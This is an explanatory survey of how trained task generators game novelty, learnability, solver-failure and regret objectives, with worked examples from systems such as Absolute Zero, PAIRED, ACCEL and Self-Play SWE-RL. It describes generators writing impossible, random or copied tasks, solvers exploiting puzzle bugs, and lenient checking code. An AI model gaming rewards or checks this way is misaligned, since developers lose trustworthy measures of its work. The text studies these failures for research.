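# How task generators game novelty, learnability and difficulty objectives

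## Task generators and the agents they train

A task generator is a program or model that produces training tasks for another AI system, the solver. Papers also call the generator a teacher, adversary, proposer, challenger, questioner or conjecturer, and the solver a student, protagonist or prover. In many designs the generator is also trained, and its reward depends on some measurable property of its tasks, such as how often the solver fails them or how much they differ from earlier ones. But a task can have the rewarded property without helping the solver learn. For example, the solver will always fail an impossible puzzle, and its success rate on a question whose answer depends on a coin flip will stay at one half however long it practises.

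### Learning from attempts

Task generators and agents both usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward instead of copying worked examples. The system attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a grader gives the attempt a numerical reward, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then adjusts the system's policy, the rule that determines how it acts, to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. In a language model, the network's weights determine the policy.

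Much of the language-model work in this field uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which collects several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success lies 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below, and the update favours the successes. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the task does not change the policy. If p is the true probability that the solver succeeds at a task, the probability that G attempts all succeed or all fail is p^G + (1−p)^G. For eight attempts, this is under 1% at p = 0.5 and about 85% at p = 0.02. The problem comes from comparing attempts with their own group, and other methods avoid it. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes scoring every success +1 and every failure −1 regardless of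 the other attempts, so that even a task with no successes changes the policy.

### Why developers automate task-making

Fixed collections of tasks tend to be either too easy or too hard for the model being trained. In *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 82.5% of the problems in MATH, a standard benchmark, before the experiment's training began. Training with GRPO on the benchmark's training problems added about four points. Scores on a harder contest, AIME 2024, rose from 24.2% to 32.5%, so training on a nearly mastered set can still help. On the difficult problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), standard GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts each, and on the rest it had no successful attempts to compare with the failures. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) includes a set of 1,250 problems on which gpt-oss-120b, an open model from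 OpenAI, failed all eight attempts.

The useful tasks lie in between, and that range shifts as the solver improves. People can't write new tasks fast enough, especially when a task needs a working environment, such as a mock shop with a database and tools. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent World Model* that two human-made collections for tool-using agents contain three and five environments, far too few to train a general agent.

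Asking a language model for more tasks doesn't work well either. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, describe the resulting tasks as typically trivial, impossible or ill-posed. They wanted coding tasks that a given solver gets right in one to three of eight attempts. Before training, their generator hit that range 10.1% of the time for a solver with 3 billion parameters and 5.3% of the time for one with 7 billion. Training the generator with a reward for hitting the range roughly doubled both figures. A trained generator is attractive because it might supply a good curriculum (the changing sequence or mix of tasks on which a solver trains) without people having to write the tasks.

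### One round of the loop

In the generator-solver loop of *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both writes and solves small puzzles about Python programs, with a different prompt for each role.

A round begins when the generator proposes a puzzle. Its prompt contains a few earlier puzzles and an instruction to write a different one. In the simplest puzzle type, the generator writes a program and an input, and the solver has to predict the output.

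The system then checks that the proposal is valid by running the program on the input in Python. It discards the proposal if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. If the program passes, its output becomes the correct answer, so the generator never has to supply one. Some check of this sort is hard to do without. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of the tasks in freshly generated web environments had a workable solution, compared with 90.7% after automatic repair.

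Next the solver attempts the puzzle several times without access to the answer. A verifier, which can be a program or a model, decides whether each attempt succeeded. Here the verifier is Python again, comparing the predicted output with the real one. The solve rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Three correct predictions in eight give a measured solve rate s of 3/8, which is a rough estimate of p. A solver with p = 0.1 will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, making the task look impossible.

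Each solver attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The generator's reward depends on the solve rate, and in Absolute Zero it is zero unless the solver both succeeded and failed at least once. The algorithm then updates both roles, which share a single set of weights in Absolute Zero, and the next round starts with a slightly different solver. Training this way, with no human-written tasks, raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4.

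Many systems run only part of this loop. The repeated attempts are the slow step, and Wolf and colleagues note that one attempt at a realistic software task can take tens of minutes. So while training their generator, they replace the solver with a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether a task will fall in the target range. Other developers do not train the generator. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent builds simulated 3D scenes for a second agent to act in, and the second agent's results go into the coding agent's next prompt, so the scenes adapt to that agent.

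### Three kinds of generator

Generators differ in how much of a task they specify. The most restricted kind sets the parameters of an existing simulator. In a maze, it places the walls, the starting point and the exit. The simulator's programmers have already decided how movement works and that reaching the exit counts as success. Research on automatic curricula of this sort is called unsupervised environment design.

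Even a very large task space can stop producing new behaviour. XLand2, the simulated world in which Google DeepMind trained an agent called AdA, has 25 billion task variants, and the training procedure prioritised those with the most learning potential. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, report that the novelty of the agent's behaviour began to level off after about a month. They attribute this to the limited richness of the task space and the size of the agent's network.

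A generator can instead write problems, as Absolute Zero and STP do. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) summarises STP as a theorem-proving system in which one model writes conjectures, a prover tries to prove them, and a formal proof checker examines every proof. The generator chooses the content of the problem but cannot alter the judge, which is the proof checker in STP and the Python interpreter in Absolute Zero. That separation is weaker in R-Zero, another system in the same summary, which has no independent judge and takes the solver's majority answer as correct.

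The third kind of generator writes the code of an environment and a check for success. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on its model of that name, describes one. Given a category such as travel planning, an agent gathers data from the internet into a database and writes tools for querying it. It then writes a task, a solution and a verification function, and makes the task harder step by step. If the solution fails verification, the agent revises the solution or the verification function until the solution passes. DeepSeek ran its model on the tasks and kept only those it solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks. The report mentions no reward for the agent that wrote the tasks, so the agent appears to have been only prompted, not trained, to write them.

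Wang and colleagues also rely on prompting. GPT-5 wrote their 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks, at a cost of about $57 per hundred environments. Each task came with code that compares the database before and after an attempt. A separate language-model judge then makes the final decision, using the code's findings and a record of the attempt. They added the judge because rigid checks in synthetic environments sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to what the agent did.

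In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which comes mostly from Meta, the generator does, by contrast, learn from reward. A single model plays two roles inside real software repositories. As generator, it plants a bug, writes a script that runs the repository's tests, writes a parser that converts the test output into a list of passes and failures, and weakens some tests so that they no longer catch the bug. As solver, it has to fix the bug. The generator's reward depends on consistency checks and on how often the solver succeeds.

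Unlike a maze generator, a generator of this third kind controls part of the scoring, because it writes some or all of the code that grades the solver's attempts. The solve rate therefore depends on that code as well as on the attempts. If a travel task forbids staying in the same hotel twice but the verification function doesn't test for it, plans that break this rule can pass and the solve rate will rise, though the task as worded is no easier. A function that requires a date format the prompt didn't mention will lower the solve rate. DeepSeek's revision step makes the solution and the verification function agree, but both may still fail to match the task as worded. Its filter of 100 attempts removes tasks that no attempt passes, but it doesn't catch verification functions that are too lenient.

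Developers have several ways to narrow this control. Wei and colleagues restore the original repository's test files before grading, so the generator controls only the script and the parser. Wolf and colleagues' software generator, which also learns from reward, may plant a bug but must not change the tests. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) prompts a language model to write new levels for Craftax, a survival game. The model can change the terrain and even the combat rules, but it must build each level's goal from achievements that the game engine already recognises. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline first draws a mathematical problem, such as managing a warehouse's stock, and solves it by conventional methods. The solution fixes the scoring rule before a language model with frozen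 weights writes an environment around the problem.

### What a generator's reward can measure

Designers have tried five main objectives for task generators. The oldest is solver failure, which rewards the generator when the solver does badly. A recent example is *COvolve* (2026), which sets generated environments against generated policies in a zero-sum game. An intermediate solve rate objective favours tasks that the solver completes some of the time, as in Absolute Zero and the bug-planting system. Novelty is difference from earlier tasks, and designers often combine it with difficulty, as in *TTSR* (2026), where the generator's reward has a term for each. Interestingness is a judgement, typically made by a language model, of whether humans would consider a task worth learning. Learning progress is the solver's measured improvement after training on a task or group of tasks.

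Developers want a solver that gets better at the tasks they care about. Each of the five objectives rewards a measurable proxy for that improvement. Even learning progress depends on which tasks the designer picks to measure it.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means scoring highly on an objective as written while failing its purpose. It doesn't require any intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, including behaviour the designer never thought of. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, mentions a typical symptom, a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

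Mitsides and colleagues describe a clear case in Craftax, a game that gives small rewards for simple things such as eating and collecting resources. They wanted the agent to practise particular skills, so each generated level had a matching goal. Without a separate reward for reaching the goal, the agent ignored it and kept collecting the easy rewards. The researchers then added a bonus for completing the goal, worth at least twice the agent's expected return in the ordinary game.

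The gaming also made the feedback to the generator less useful. A level that the agent ignored had the same low solve rate as a level that was too hard for it, so the language model writing the next level could not distinguish the two.

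## What counts as a generator gaming its objective

In the Craftax example, the solver gamed its reward. A generator games its objective when its score rises or stays high through tasks that do not serve the score's purpose, and when optimisation on that score led it to produce those tasks. The second condition is needed because a generator can also write useless tasks for reasons unrelated to its reward.

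Two formal definitions of reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, carry over to generators with small changes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a true reward and a proxy "hackable" if some change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. For a generator g, let S(g) be the average score of its tasks, and let V(g) be how much a solver improves, on the tasks its developers care about, after training on them. The pair is hackable if the generator could change from some g to some g′ with

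S(g′) > S(g) and V(g′) < V(g).

That only shows gaming is possible. To decide whether it has happened, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares the result with a "base policy", the ordinary behaviour under which the proxy looked reasonable. The paper counts it as reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. A controller trained to maximise speed made total commuting time longer than it was under the human-like driving.

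The obvious base policy for a generator is the same model before training. The test then compares a solver trained on the trained generator's tasks with one trained on the untrained generator's. A generator can pass this test even if it got worse late in training. In the theorem-proving runs in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a generator trained on solve rate alone began to produce needlessly complicated problems, but its solver still proved more theorems than one trained on an untrained generator's problems. By Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold this is not reward hacking, although Bailey and colleagues call it that. It does fit the looser definition, because the reward led to problems that did not help. Comparing the generator with its own earlier checkpoints would catch this kind of late decline better.

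### Four tasks under three scores

Suppose a generator can write only four tasks. The solver has already mastered the first. It solves the second, the frontier task, half the time and would solve it 90% of the time after practice. The third, the coin-flip task, asks the solver to guess the result of a hidden fair coin toss. The fourth, the impossible task, has no correct answer. Learning progress here is the change in p, the solver's success rate on a task, after training on that task.

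| Task | p before training | p after training | Solver failure, 1−p | Learnability score, p(1−p) | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A generator rewarded for solver failure earns the most by writing the impossible task. Absolute Zero prevents this by giving no reward for a task that the solver never solves. But under this rule the frontier and coin-flip tasks both earn 0.5, and a task whose solve rate stays at p = 0.1 would earn 0.9.

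The learnability score p(1−p) is the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1. It is correctly zero for mastered and impossible tasks, which, as *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) points out, contribute nothing to the update under many training algorithms. But rewards can vary because some attempts are better than others or because some are luckier, and p(1−p) treats both the same. On the coin-flip task, all the variance comes from luck, yet GRPO will still reinforce whatever the lucky attempts did. These updates cancel out on average, but each one adds noise.

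Only learning progress separates the frontier task from the coin flip, and only if it is measured precisely enough. With eight attempts before training and eight after, a coin-flip task will show an apparent gain of 0.5 or more in success rate about 4% of the time.

The table also scores each task separately, so a hundred reworded copies of the frontier task would each get 0.25 for learnability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that p(1−p) does not measure novelty or diversity.

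Real tasks with equal solve rates do differ in how much a model improves on them. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, trained a small language model on 2,048 mathematics problems for 20 passes and tracked its success on each. Among problems that started with similar success rates, some improved steadily, some stayed flat and some got worse. They sorted the problems into six such patterns, and 256 problems that appeared in separate training runs mostly received the same label each time (Cohen's kappa of 0.776, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Training on only the roughly 41% they classed as learnable matched the final accuracy of the full set in 3.6 times fewer steps. Some of that saving comes from dropping problems the model had mastered or almost never solved, which a solve-rate filter would also have removed.

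### Why gaming should be expected

The argument has four premises:

1. The score is a proxy for the solver's improvement.
2. Training or selection optimises the generator on that score.
3. Some of the tasks the generator can produce score highly and teach nothing.
4. Optimisation finds those tasks.

One objection to the first premise is that developers often never say what the score is for. Wolf and colleagues judge their generator by the share of its tasks that fall in the target range of solve rates. Training doubled that share, which is a success and not gaming if the whole purpose was to hit the range. But the same training also concentrated the coding puzzles for the smaller solver in fewer topics. The most common topic went from about 32% of the puzzles to about 74%, and nearly all of those were about sorting and ordering. This counts as gaming if the purpose was to train a solver well.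 That seems closer to what Wolf and colleagues intended, because they say that tasks should be useful for training and they try to undo the concentration.

Other researchers do state the purpose. *No Regrets* (2024) selects levels by p(1−p) on the grounds that levels an agent sometimes solves offer the most room for improvement. The derivation it cites covers two simple learning settings. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) describes p(1−p) as a proxy for whether a level is near the solver's frontier, not a direct measure of future improvement. If developers state no purpose, anyone who accuses their generator of gaming has to propose one and defend it.

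The second premise is false for a generator that only follows a prompt. GPT-5 wrote Wang and colleagues' environments without any reward, so a flaw in one of them is an ordinary mistake. DeepSeek's pipeline is a borderline case. Its agent apparently received no reward either, but the developers discarded tasks their model never solved, and choosing among outputs is a mild form of optimisation.

Selection can also be much stronger than that. Obando-Ceron and colleagues study a method called Prioritized Level Replay. Its generator proposes levels without regard to the solver, and a scoring rule picks which stored levels the solver plays again. The generator never learns, but the curriculum still moves towards high-scoring levels. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) warn in *OMNI* that selecting by regret, the gap between the best known result on a task and the solver's average, can favour tasks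 with more randomness and less to learn. The premise therefore applies to the generator and the selection rule together.

The third premise may fail when a generator has too few choices to produce a bad task. If it can only place walls in a maze, and a program rejects mazes with no route to the exit, it cannot produce an impossible or ambiguous task. Skalse and colleagues' results give this objection some support. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each equally valuable to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice that earns more reward cleans fewer rooms. A reward that counts only the attic can be hacked, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms. They prove that some safe and non-trivial pair of rewards exists for any finite set of policies. But if the agent can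 choose any probabilistic policy, a pair is safe only when one of the two rewards is constant.

A language model that writes free text or code is much closer to the unrestricted case. The probability that it produces a given task can be adjusted, and coin-flip tasks are easy to write. The theorem is only a guide here because it assumes that rewards add up over behaviour, but the hundredth copy of a task teaches less than the first. Even with a finite set of choices, the proof that some safe proxy exists does not show that p(1−p) is safe.

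The fourth premise is a tendency, because training may stop before the generator finds the bad tasks. Bailey and colleagues say they saw the degradation only because their runs were longer than earlier ones. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy goes wrong in general. They built small artificial worlds such as grids and trees, made proxies by blending the true reward with a random one, and optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

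They explain this geometrically. All the policies available in such a world form a solid with flat faces, and each reward defines an uphill direction through it. If the proxy's direction is close to the true reward's, following the proxy uphill at first also raises the true reward. At the surface, however, the path has to follow a face or an edge, and the best edge for the proxy can lead downhill on the true reward.

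The 19.3% depends on how Karwowski and colleagues sampled their worlds and proxies, so it is not an estimate for task generators. Skalse and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues in which hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

These experiments also leave out the drop in a useful task's score as the solver learns it. When the frontier task in the table reaches p = 0.9, its learnability score has dropped from 0.25 to 0.09, while the coin flip still scores 0.25. A generator has to keep finding new frontier tasks to maintain its score, but it can reuse one coin flip forever. This makes the fourth premise more plausible for long runs with a learning solver than one would conclude from the general figures.

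### Failures that look like gaming

If the generator's score stays high while the solver stops improving, the generator may be gaming its objective. Several other problems produce similar symptoms but need different fixes.

The solver may be cheating on sound tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, in versions that let the player find a hidden solution or exploit a bug. For most models and games, cheating became more common as the puzzles got harder. A generator that makes sound tasks harder can therefore increase cheating, which inflates the solve rate. To check whether this is happening, developers can regrade the successful attempts with an independent check, close the loophole and train the solver again on the same tasks. If the solver now learns, the tasks were sound. Solver cheating and generator gaming can overlap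 when the generator writes the checking code, because its reward might favour checks that a solver can sometimes fool. In that case, exploitable checks should become more common as the generator trains.

A generator may also repeat topics and phrasings that its pretraining made likely, even before anyone rewards it for writing tasks. For example, Wolf and colleagues' untrained generator wrote 32% of its puzzles on one topic. Comparing a generator with the same model before training, or with a copy trained on a different score, separates this kind of repetition from gaming.

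*CompassPlay* (2026) contains a comparison of the second sort. Its generator sees a theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a new one. One version of the reward is high when training on the new theorem's proof would change the solver's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the old one's. The generator can easily earn this reward by copying the old theorem, and by iteration 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were close copies. Under a reward of 1−s, the share of copies fell below 1% by iteration 40. Each version ran only once, but both used the same starting model and set-up, so a difference this large is hard to attribute to pretraining.

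Sometimes the generator has run out of new tasks rather than gamed its objective. Bailey and colleagues tried a generator with frozen weights, which cannot learn to game anything. Its supply of problems suitable for training still shrank as the solver learned to solve them. A trained generator can also run out of new tasks. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the generator writes short programs and the solver predicts their output. Late in one stable run, fewer than 1% of the generator's proposals qualified for the training data. In a similar run, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored tasks until about step 440, and then stalled.

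An exhausted generator differs from a gaming one in how many of its tasks still score well. The exhausted generator produces fewer and fewer high-scoring tasks, while the gaming generator produces plenty, but the solver gains nothing from them. Exhaustion can turn into gaming if the only high-scoring tasks left to find are ones that don't help the solver.

The fault can also lie in how the solver trains. Bailey and colleagues tried a training algorithm called CISPO, which compares attempts within a group as GRPO does, and the solver's answers quickly became almost identical across attempts. Solve rates clustered at 0 and 1 because the solver got each problem right every time or wrong every time. The generator then received almost no reward and stopped learning. Intermediate solve rates returned when the solver used a different algorithm and the generator's reward stayed the same. This failure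 differs from gaming, which would have kept the generator's reward high. Measuring how much the solver's answers vary is a quick first check for this problem.

A solver can lose its ability to learn in less visible ways. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained agents on simulated physics tasks. In the most complex setting, Prioritized Level Replay kept giving high priority to levels on which the agent had a low solve rate and a low p(1−p), which looks much like a gamed score. They then changed only the agent's training, by limiting the size of the network's weights and changing how it learned to predict future reward. Solve rates and returns went up, and the changes also helped with two other ways of choosing levels. The solver was therefore responsible for at least part of the poor learning. The curriculum may still have contributed, since a solver that learns better also changes which levels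 are selected.

### Bad tasks and a correctly graded solver

In ordinary specification gaming, the system that exploits the reward is also the one that behaves badly. Skalse and colleagues mention the example of a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. The designers could see this behaviour and correct the reward. When a generator games its objective, the error enters the training data of another system, the solver. The solver may then be badly trained even if it attempts every task without exploiting its own reward and always receives the correct grade.

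Pu and colleagues' experiments show how large the damage can be. Their gate, which filters tasks before they enter the training data, admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate in place, training raised the accuracy of a solver graded against the real outputs from about 14% to 71%. When they removed the gate and kept the same rewards, the solver's final accuracy was 0.2%. The training data had filled with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or side effects, so a correct grade no longer carried useful information. In a toy language where every valid program has exactly one output, a solver graded the same way and trained without the gate ended at 50%, close to its starting accuracy of about 53%.

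That comparison included only trained generators, so it does not show whether the reward made ambiguous programs more common or the model would have written them anyway. Writing them counts as gaming only if the reward made them more common. The harm to the solver is the same in both cases, and changing the generator's reward does not undo it. Pu and colleagues' system stores up to 16,384 tasks and keeps reusing old ones, so bad tasks remain in use after the generator stops writing them. Training on those tasks has also already changed the solver's weights, and the solver's attempts determine the generator's next scores.

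## Rewarding the agent's failure, and regret as a correction

The simplest way to get hard tasks from a generator is to reward it when the solver does badly. If U is the solver's average return on a task, the generator's reward is −U. Engineers use the same idea in robust control, where they design a controller for the worst disturbances an opponent could produce so that it will also handle milder ones.

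Rewarding failure is reasonable as long as every task the generator can produce is solvable. Otherwise, impossible tasks earn the highest reward, as in the earlier table of four tasks. This remains true however skilled the solver becomes, so the generator never has an incentive to switch to other tasks.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) tests this objective in two simulators. In mazes, the objective rewarded the generator for putting the goal where no path could reach it. In the other, the solver controlled a hopping robot and the generator applied extra torques to its joints. The researchers raised the limit on these torques from a tenth of the robot's own strength to full strength over 300 training iterations. At full strength, the generator could make the task impossible, and the solver's reward fell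 to zero for the rest of training.

Developers can rule out impossible tasks by setting limits on the agent's return by hand. POET, an earlier system, evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that POET keeps only courses on which the walker's return is between 50 and 300. Developers have to choose new limits for each new simulator, and the system spends computation on courses it then discards.

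### Regret

Regret replaces the solver's return with a comparison. For a solver with policy π on a level θ (one particular setting of the simulator, such as one maze),

Regret(π, θ) = U(best policy for θ, θ) − U(π, θ).

Even the best policy fails on an impossible level, so regret is zero. It is also zero on a level the solver has mastered. Regret is high only where the solver does badly and some other policy would do well.

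An example from Dennis and colleagues shows how using regret instead of return changes the choice of solver. Policy A earns 0 on both of two levels. Policy B earns 100 on one level and −1 on the other, where no policy can succeed. A has the better worst-case return, 0 against −1, but B has the far better worst-case regret, 1 against 100. A minimax regret policy is one with the smallest possible worst-case regret.

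The difficulty is that nobody knows the best policy for a new level. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the antagonist, to stand in for it. One round goes as follows:

1. The generator builds a level. In the maze experiments it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls on a grid of 13 by 13 squares.
2. The solver and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
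3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the solver's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the generator and the antagonist to increase this difference and the solver to reduce it.

An impossible maze now earns the generator nothing, because both agents fail. When only the solver fails, the generator earns more if the antagonist finishes in fewer steps, which favors easier mazes. An agent that reaches the goal after M of a possible T steps earns 1 − 0.9M/T, so with 250 steps allowed, an antagonist that needs 25 steps earns 0.91 and one that needs 200 earns 0.28. In theory, the generator should therefore look for the easiest maze that the solver cannot yet solve, and move to harder ones as the solver learns.

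### What PAIRED guarantees

Dennis and colleagues prove that the solver has a minimax regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The proof also requires that the generator and antagonist could not do better by changing their behaviour together. Without that requirement, they prove only that the solver does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

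Under a second theorem, a minimax regret policy will solve every solvable level if two conditions hold. Some single policy must be able to solve them all, and the gap between the lowest return for a success and the highest return for a failure must exceed the spread of returns within both successes and failures. The maze reward doesn't meet the second condition, because successes earn anything from 0.1 to 1, a spread of 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the paper's maze experiments, although the method may still work there.

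Regret worked to some extent as a correction. The researchers trained solvers on mazes made by PAIRED, by a generator rewarded for the solver's failure, or by random placement, then tested them on mazes designed by people. Each figure comes from ten trials with each of five trained solvers.

| Training mazes | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Rewarded for solver failure | 10% | 0% |
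| Random placement | 0% | 0% |

With the hopping robot, PAIRED kept the task feasible after the torque limit was removed. These were good results in 2020, but the advantage over random mazes has not held up. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found that PAIRED did about as well as random placement in its maze experiments.

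PAIRED also needs the generator to produce some solvable levels from the start. Dennis and colleagues tried a version in which the generator chose the contents of each grid square in turn. The longest routes its solvers completed averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the version above. The researchers suspect that an untrained generator of this kind produces mostly impossible mazes. Both agents then fail and every maze earns zero, so the generator gets no feedback on which changes would help.

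### When the estimate is wrong

The antagonist can be too weak to reveal a solver's regret. Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to the mazes, and in some the agent had to fetch the key to reach the goal. The antagonist trains on the same mazes as the solver, and if neither has learned to use a key, both fail. The estimated regret is then zero, just as for an impossible maze, so the generator gets no reward for building mazes that need the key. PAIRED's solvers did extremely badly on test mazes of this type.

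The estimate can also be too high, because it uses the antagonist's best attempt. In the coin-flip task, with a new toss for every attempt, no policy can average more than 0.5, so the true regret is zero. But an antagonist with four attempts succeeds at least once 94% of the time, so its best return averages 0.94. The solver's mean return is 0.5, which makes the estimated regret 0.44. Training cannot reduce this number, so a generator could be rewarded for the task indefinitely. This is a version of the preference for randomness that Zhang and colleagues warned about in *OMNI*.

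Other methods drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the solver's own predictions. During training, many solvers learn a value function, which predicts the remaining return from any point in an attempt. One popular score, positive value loss, measures how far the results exceed those predictions and counts shortfalls as zero. On the coin toss, a solver that correctly predicts 0.5 beats its prediction by 0.5 half the time, so its average score is 0.25. Another score, MaxMC, subtracts the predicted value from the highest return the solver has achieved on the level, so one lucky attempt can permanently raise the score.

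Both scores tend to be low on impossible levels, where the solver never gets a good result. But Mead and colleagues note that the scores also tend to be high on levels the solver already solves most of the time, and that they track the learnability score p(1−p) poorly.

### When the generator is unstable

Even with a good estimate, a generator can be hard to train because it has to design a whole level before it receives any reward, and the two agents that determine the reward keep changing. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes what went wrong with PAIRED in a car-racing game, where the generator sets 12 points that define a track.

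Early in training, the generator found tracks on which the antagonist did well and the solver did badly, and the solver never caught up. The tracks became much simpler after about 2 million steps, but the antagonist still beat the solver on them, so the generator kept making them. After 5 million steps, the solver could not complete simple round tracks that the antagonist completed easily.

The regret here was real, because the antagonist used the same learning algorithm on the same tracks, so the solver could in principle have done much better. The generator had found easy tasks that the solver failed, as PAIRED's theory predicts, but the solver did not learn from them. High regret shows that better performance is possible, but the solver may not reach it by practising on that level.

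Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first gave the generator and both agents an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices varied. The second trained the solver partly to imitate the antagonist and, in some versions, the antagonist to imitate the solver. In the racing game, the entropy bonus was enough to escape the cycle of easy tracks, and adding imitation in both directions gave the best results on tracks modelled on real Formula 1 circuits. Because all three networks received the bonus at once, this doesn't show whether the generator or the solver mainly caused the cycle.

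A related problem occurred in mazes, where the generator's choices narrowed to a few designs before training was over. Solvers trained with the original PAIRED on mazes with 25 walls had an average solve rate of 24% on 12 harder mazes. The entropy bonus raised this to 45%, and the bonus with one-way imitation raised it to 59%. Imitation without the bonus gave 18%. A version of Prioritized Level Replay, which only selects among random levels, reached 64% without training a generator.

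Parker-Holder and colleagues' ACCEL also has no trained generator. It starts with simple levels, such as empty rooms, and makes small random edits to those with high estimated regret, for example by adding or removing a few walls. The solver tries each edited level without learning from it, and if the level's estimated regret is high enough, ACCEL stores it for later training. The method relies on the assumption that a small edit usually changes regret only a little, so levels similar to a useful one are often useful too.

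On mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than those in training, Parker-Holder and colleagues' ACCEL solvers succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for Prioritized Level Replay. Solvers trained with random placement or PAIRED failed. But ACCEL still depends on a good score. It uses positive value loss as its score, and when Mediratta and colleagues combined its editing with PAIRED's two-agent estimate instead, the results were worse in mazes and on the walker's obstacle courses.

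Instability also weakens PAIRED's theoretical guarantee, which depends on reaching an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that a system of neural networks like PAIRED is unlikely to reach it. In their alternative, the generator only adjusts the probabilities of levels in a fixed collection and receives a bonus for spreading them out. They prove that this version converges to a point where neither the generator nor the agent can gain much from small changes. The version they tested drops some of the proof's assumptions because it performed better without them. It beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

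### Regret that no training can remove

Regret compares the solver with the best policy for one particular level. That policy can exploit facts about the level that the solver cannot find out. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end in one maze and at the right end in the other, and the solver can't see which maze it is in. The correct choice earns 1 and the wrong one earns −1.

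Suppose the solver goes left with probability r. The best policy for the left-goal maze always goes left and earns 1, while the solver averages r − (1−r) = 2r − 1. Its regret is 2(1−r) in that maze and 2r in the right-goal maze. The solver minimizes its worst-case regret at r = 0.5, where its regret is 1 in both mazes. If it goes one way more often, the generator can choose the maze with the goal on the other side and get a regret above 1.

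Suppose the generator also produces ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. All of these mazes are solvable, and the solver can tell them apart from the T-mazes.

| Level | Best return | Solver's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, solver guesses evenly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary maze, never solved | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary maze, always solved | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

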